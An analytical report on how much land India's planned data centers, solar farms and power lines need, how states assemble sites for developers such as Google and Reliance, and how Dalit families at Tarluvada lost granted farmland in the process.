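Data centers themselves need little land. Even at the generous spacing of Google's hub in Visakhapatnam, 26.3 GW would fit on about 15,800 acres, roughly a tenth of the area of Mumbai. Solar farms to run those sites around the clock would need nearly thirty times as much land, but they can go in deserts. Sites that combine a strong grid connection, water, fiber and undisputed ownership are much scarcer. State governments often assemble such sites and sell them at a discount. Andhra Pradesh did this at Tarluvada, Google's main site, by taking back farmland it had granted to landless families in the 1970s.

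### Acres per megawatt

The state puts Google's hub at 1 GW on 601 acres, or 0.6 acres per MW. Power Peak Digest reports that CtrlS, an Indian data center operator, plans to fit 600 MW of IT load on 40 acres at Chandanvelly, an industrial park near Hyderabad. That is 0.07 acres per MW. At that density, Google's land could hold about 9 GW, more than the government expects nationwide by 2030.

Part of the ninefold difference comes from what each figure counts. *Tarluvada IT Hub* (Yasaswini, 2026) reports that the hub's official filings give a total power requirement of about 2.1 GW for all three sites. On that basis, Google needs 0.28 acres per MW. At a PUE of 1.4, CtrlS's park would draw 840 MW and need 0.05 acres per MW, which narrows the difference to sixfold.

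Building height probably explains most of the rest. The approved plans for Google's three campuses include about 421,000 square meters of floor space, equal to 18% of the land area. If CtrlS needs as much floor space per megawatt, it will have to fit 165,000 square meters on a 162,000-square-meter plot. Buildings covering a third of the plot would need about three floors.

CtrlS also plans a gas-insulated substation, which needs less land because its high-voltage equipment is packed into metal enclosures filled with insulating gas. An ordinary outdoor substation for the 900 MW it may eventually supply could take up much of the 40 acres. CtrlS has secured 250 MW for its first phase, so fitting 900 MW on the site is still only a plan.

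Google's partners have enough land to spread the buildings out. The News Minute reports that two of the campuses need space for more than 350 diesel generators and that the developer's proposals describe 1 GW at each, so some of the land may be for later expansion. Low buildings are also quicker to finish, and Google may value that speed more than the land it would save by building upward.

The next table uses three projects' land use to estimate how much land the government's 2030 projection and the power ministry's 26.3 GW would require. Andhra Pradesh approved 854 acres for Reliance in Vizianagaram, the district north of Visakhapatnam, and the Reliance row assumes that this land is for the company's 1 GW project.

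| Basis | Acres per MW | Land for 8 GW | Land for 26.3 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CtrlS, Hyderabad | 0.07 | 530 acres | 1,750 acres |
| Google, Visakhapatnam | 0.60 | 4,800 acres | 15,800 acres |
| Reliance, Vizianagaram | 0.85 | 6,800 acres | 22,500 acres |

City sites will be more like CtrlS's and coastal campuses more like Google's, so 26.3 GW will probably need well under 20,000 acres. If the 26.3 GW is the power of whole sites, Google's filings imply only about 7,300 acres.

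Supporting businesses need some land too. Andhra Pradesh has allotted 91 acres near Tarluvada for a logistics park to serve Google's hub, according to *Andhra Pradesh government allots 91 acres for logistics park* (Peri, 2026).

### Land for solar farms and power lines

Google's hub would draw about 1 GW on average, assuming a maximum of 1.4 GW and a load factor of 70%. Generating that much electricity over a year would take 4 GW of solar panels running at an average of 25% of capacity. At 4 acres per MW, a common rule of thumb, the panels would cover 16,000 acres, about 27 times the area of the campuses.

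Both assumptions are close to recent Indian experience. Adani Green's solar farms generated an average of 24.0% of their capacity in FY26, Power Peak Digest reported. The company plans about 30 GW, mostly solar, on 538 square kilometers at Khavda in Gujarat, or 4.4 acres per MW. Developers at Bikaner had acquired about 15,000 acres for 6 GW, or 2.5 acres per MW, though they may not have finished buying.

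Land under transmission lines is harder to count because farmers can usually keep growing crops there. A 765 kV double-circuit line in India normally needs a corridor 67 meters wide. The interstate scheme that includes the Pendurthi substation has about 650 km of such lines, so its corridors would cover roughly 10,800 acres. The tower bases might take only 160 acres of that. Since the substation could carry about 4.3 GW, each gigawatt would need some 2,500 acres of corridor.

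| Use | Constant 1 GW | 26.3 GW at a 70% load factor |
|---|---|---|
| Campuses, at Google's spacing | 600 acres | 15,800 acres |
| Solar farms that match a year's use | 16,000 acres | 295,000 acres |
| Solar farms that run the sites day and night, with batteries | 24,000 acres | 440,000 acres |
| Transmission corridors | 2,500 acres | 66,000 acres |

The largest figure, 440,000 acres, is about 0.05% of India's land area and 0.3% of what the government classes as wasteland. Building on wasteland can still harm people, because they graze animals and gather fuel on much of it.

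Solar farms also have to go where land is cheap. Andhra Pradesh's top cash rate for land at Tarluvada was 5 million rupees ($56,000) an acre. Buying 16,000 acres at that price would cost about $890 million, adding about 45% to the $2 billion cost of 4 GW of panels. At the same price, Google's 601 acres would cost $33 million, or 0.2% of its planned investment, so a data center company can outbid almost anyone for a good site.

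However, few sites are suitable. Ashish Mittal of the consultancy Crisil Intelligence named grid connectivity, site location and water as the industry's three main challenges, according to webindia123's *Grid connectivity, land and water availability key hurdles*. BehanBox's *‘Distributing Land Like Candy’* (2026) similarly says that land becomes a strategic purchase where transmission lines, fiber routes and water meet.

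India has plenty of land for data centers, but a 40-acre plot with a 900 MW substation is worth far more to a developer than 600 acres without one. Prices around chosen sites fit this explanation. Land prices in Visakhapatnam have risen by an average of more than 45% since the city announced its development plans, the local head of a property developers' association told AFP. At Meerkhanpet near Hyderabad, where Amazon is building, prices have risen five- or sixfold in two years, according to BehanBox.

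### How developers get a site

A developer can buy directly from private owners. This suits a small city plot, but a 300-acre campus on farmland could mean negotiating with 150 families who own two acres each, and any of them could hold out.

Most large developers therefore go to a state industrial corporation, such as the Andhra Pradesh Industrial Infrastructure Corporation (APIIC). These corporations choose the land, speed up approvals and transfer titles to companies. Some of their land already belongs to the government. They obtain the rest by agreement, by pooling or by compulsory acquisition.

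Under land pooling, owners give up farmland in exchange for smaller plots with roads and services. Andhra Pradesh pooled more than 30,000 acres for its new capital, Amaravati, which is well above the highest estimate of the land needed for 26.3 GW of data centers. Owners gain if the developed plots become valuable, but BehanBox reports that tenant farmers without formal title got nothing at Amaravati.

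A 2013 national law governs compulsory land acquisition and requires a social impact assessment, which records who depends on the land and how losing it would affect them. When the land is for a private company, 80% of affected families must consent. For a public-private partnership, the threshold is 70%. Compensation can reach four times market value in rural areas and twice market value in cities, and displaced families are entitled to help with resettlement.

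States can weaken these protections. Andhra Pradesh exempted rural infrastructure and industrial corridors from the assessment and the consent rule. States can also transfer land already in their land banks to companies without going through the 2013 process. Researchers told BehanBox that they knew of no documented social impact assessment for any proposed or unfinished data center in India.

Government orders show what the state pays landowners and what it charges companies:

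| Land | Order | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial corridor near Rambilli, 1,143 acres | November 2018 | Owners receive 2 million rupees an acre, plus the value of trees and buildings |
| Google's three sites, initially 480 acres | October 2025 | 25% discount, no stamp duty or registration charges |
| Reliance in Vizianagaram, 854 acres | May 2026 | 25% discount, no stamp duty or registration charges |
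| City land beside the Mudasarlova campus, 5.84 acres | August 2026 | Rent of 3% of the official land value, rising 5% every five years |

The first row, from the Government of Andhra Pradesh's *G.O.MS.No. 160* (2018), is a local precedent for compulsory acquisition, not part of Google's site. The Week's *Google’s Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22 000 cr as incentives* (2025) reports that the Google order also offers up to 15 acres for a cable landing station, and that the discount is based on a state policy called Land Incentive for Tech Hubs. TaxTMI reports that Reliance must pay 75% of the land cost once acquisition begins. The state is also helping with water, as APIIC will study a jointly owned desalination plant for the site.

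The land discounts are a small part of the project's incentives. If APIIC's full price were 5 million rupees an acre, 25% off 601 acres would save Google's partners about 750 million rupees ($8.3 million), or 0.3% of the total. The companies gain much more from having the state deal with hundreds of landholders for them.

The lease of city land is also cheap because the rent rises only 5% every five years, or about 1% a year, so inflation will steadily reduce its real value. Before the state approved the lease, a leader of the Communist Party of India (Marxist) alleged that someone had fenced off about seven acres of municipal land there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Data Centre Sparks Land Row As CPM Leader Alleges Illegal Allocation*.

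Buying from the state doesn't guarantee clear title either. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India (2013) found that APIIC lacked formal transfer orders for 49,046 acres it held, three times the land 26.3 GW would need at Google's spacing. Developers seem aware of the risk. In August 2026, after a proposal from Adani, the state agreed to stronger title guarantees at Tarluvada and Rambilli, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AP Government Okays Lease of Land in Vizag*.

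If landholders later win more compensation, the same order caps the developers' share at 10% of the land price, so the public would probably have to pay most of a large award.

### The farmland at Tarluvada

In the 1970s, Andhra Pradesh gave about 50 landless Dalit families at Tarluvada two acres each. Dalits are communities at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy. The families received conditional titles known as D-pattas, and a 1977 state law barred them from transferring the land, to keep it from richer buyers.

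In BehanBox's *The Data Center Has Taken Everything*, one of the farmers, Relli Ramakrishna, says families spent nearly a decade clearing rocks and thickets before they could farm. Another, Pyla Kondamma, grew cashews, mangoes and vegetables, and earned about 80,000 rupees ($890) per acre each year after expenses.

Estimates of the Dalit families' share of the 308 acres acquired at Tarluvada range from 110 to 204 acres, according to Yasaswini. The estimates may differ because the higher one includes land without recorded titles. Fifty grants of two acres would total 100 acres, close to the lower estimate.

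In mid-2025, officials offered to survey the land and correct old errors in the records. Ramakrishna says they promised that families would keep their farms, then used the survey to prepare the acquisition. She recalls that when she refused to leave, an official told her the government could reclaim the land whenever it needed it. About 15 families gave in early, and the rest followed. Kondamma had proposed that the state use 100 vacant acres nearby instead of the farms.

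The state first offered a base rate of 1.7 million rupees an acre, then raised it to 2 million after farmers objected. It paid two and a half times that rate, or 5 million rupees an acre, according to The Business Standard's *Giant data centre over land belonging to Dalits sparking protests*. The legal maximum, four times the base rate, would have been 8 million. Kondamma says officials later cut the cash to 4 million rupees and promised a fifth of an acre for each acre taken, plus a contract job and a shop for each household.

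Farmers without recorded titles were paid less. The state raised their rate from 0.85 million to 1 million rupees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AP Government Starts Paying Farmers Providing Land for Google Data Centre*.

At 6% interest, 4 million rupees in cash would bring in 240,000 rupees a year, three times Kondamma's income from an acre. But inflation would erode that income, and she says families must divide the money among five or six children, whose shares would be too small to buy new farmland.

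It is also hard to say whether the price was fair, because the ban on transfers meant the land had no normal market. The village head said brokers had offered 11.5 million rupees an acre, more than twice the state's best offer. The local legislator, Ganta Srinivasa Rao, dismissed such offers as false promises from middlemen.

About eight months after giving up the land, Kondamma said the state had delivered only part of the cash and none of the land, jobs or shops. Her family farmed two acres, but the new survey recorded 1.6. At 4 million rupees an acre, the 0.4-acre difference is worth 1.6 million rupees ($18,000). Ramakrishna's family gave up four acres and received payment for two. The state could at least keep its promise of land. It acquired about 42 acres at Tarluvada that it had not handed to the developer, just enough to give back a fifth of an acre for each of the 204 acres.

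The state argues that the holders agreed and received better terms than usual. Officials cite written consent from 51 of them. Chief Minister Naidu said the government does not normally raise compensation after announcing it but made an exception for this project. He also blamed people acting for politicians for a court case filed in the names of farmers, one of whom had died. Some farmers have complained that others filed cases in their names without their knowledge, which supports part of his account. The government told AFP that it is also building new homes for people who lived on the site.

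The 51 signatures roughly match the number of original grants, so nearly all the titled families probably signed. But their signatures are weak evidence that they chose freely if officials told them, as both women say, that the state could take the land anyway. An independent assessment before the survey would have recorded who farmed each plot and given families a chance to object in public.

The land's legal status is uncertain too. The News Minute reports that the environmental clearance for Tarluvada states that nearly 90% of the site is in a reserve forest, but relies on a national survey map that shows no forest there. The local forest officer did not object to the project. E. A. S. Sarma, a retired senior civil servant who campaigns on environmental issues, argues that a map alone can't prove the site isn't legally forest. If it is, the state may have needed the central government's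 approval before transferring the land.

Better compensation would have cost the project very little. At 5 million rupees an acre, the 308 acres come to about $17 million, and doubling the rate would add the same amount again. By the earlier estimate, leaving 1 GW of finished buildings without power costs more than that every two weeks.

The temple that owns the Adavivaram site got a better deal than the Tarluvada families. By the state's figures, the temple's 160 acres, which the state has leased to the developer, should bring in about 1.6 million rupees an acre each year. At that rate, the temple will receive more per acre in less than three years than the families' 4 million rupees, and it will still own the land. Adavivaram is closer to the city, so its land should be worth more, but a lease at Tarluvada could also have given families a lasting income.

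### Disputes near Mumbai and Hyderabad

In June 2024, authorities in Mumbai demolished Jai Bhim Nagar, a settlement of around 650 mostly Dalit households, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The developer, Hiranandani Group, plans a data center inside the same township. BehanBox puts the number of demolished homes at 504 and links the demolition to the data center's expansion, but the timing alone does not prove that the expansion caused it. Many residents of such settlements have no formal title to their land, so the compensation rules for landowners may not help them.

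At Mekaguda, near Hyderabad, the Communist Party of India (Marxist) alleges that farmers received 770,000 rupees ($8,600) for land worth over 10 million rupees, though BehanBox does not say whether these figures are per acre. A study by the Digital Empowerment Foundation, an Indian nonprofit, found that women in the area did not distinguish the data centers from nearby chemical plants. Families at Tarluvada learned from other villagers, not officials, that the buyer was Google. Sellers who don't know what a company plans to build are unlikely to negotiate a price that reflects the land's value to the company.
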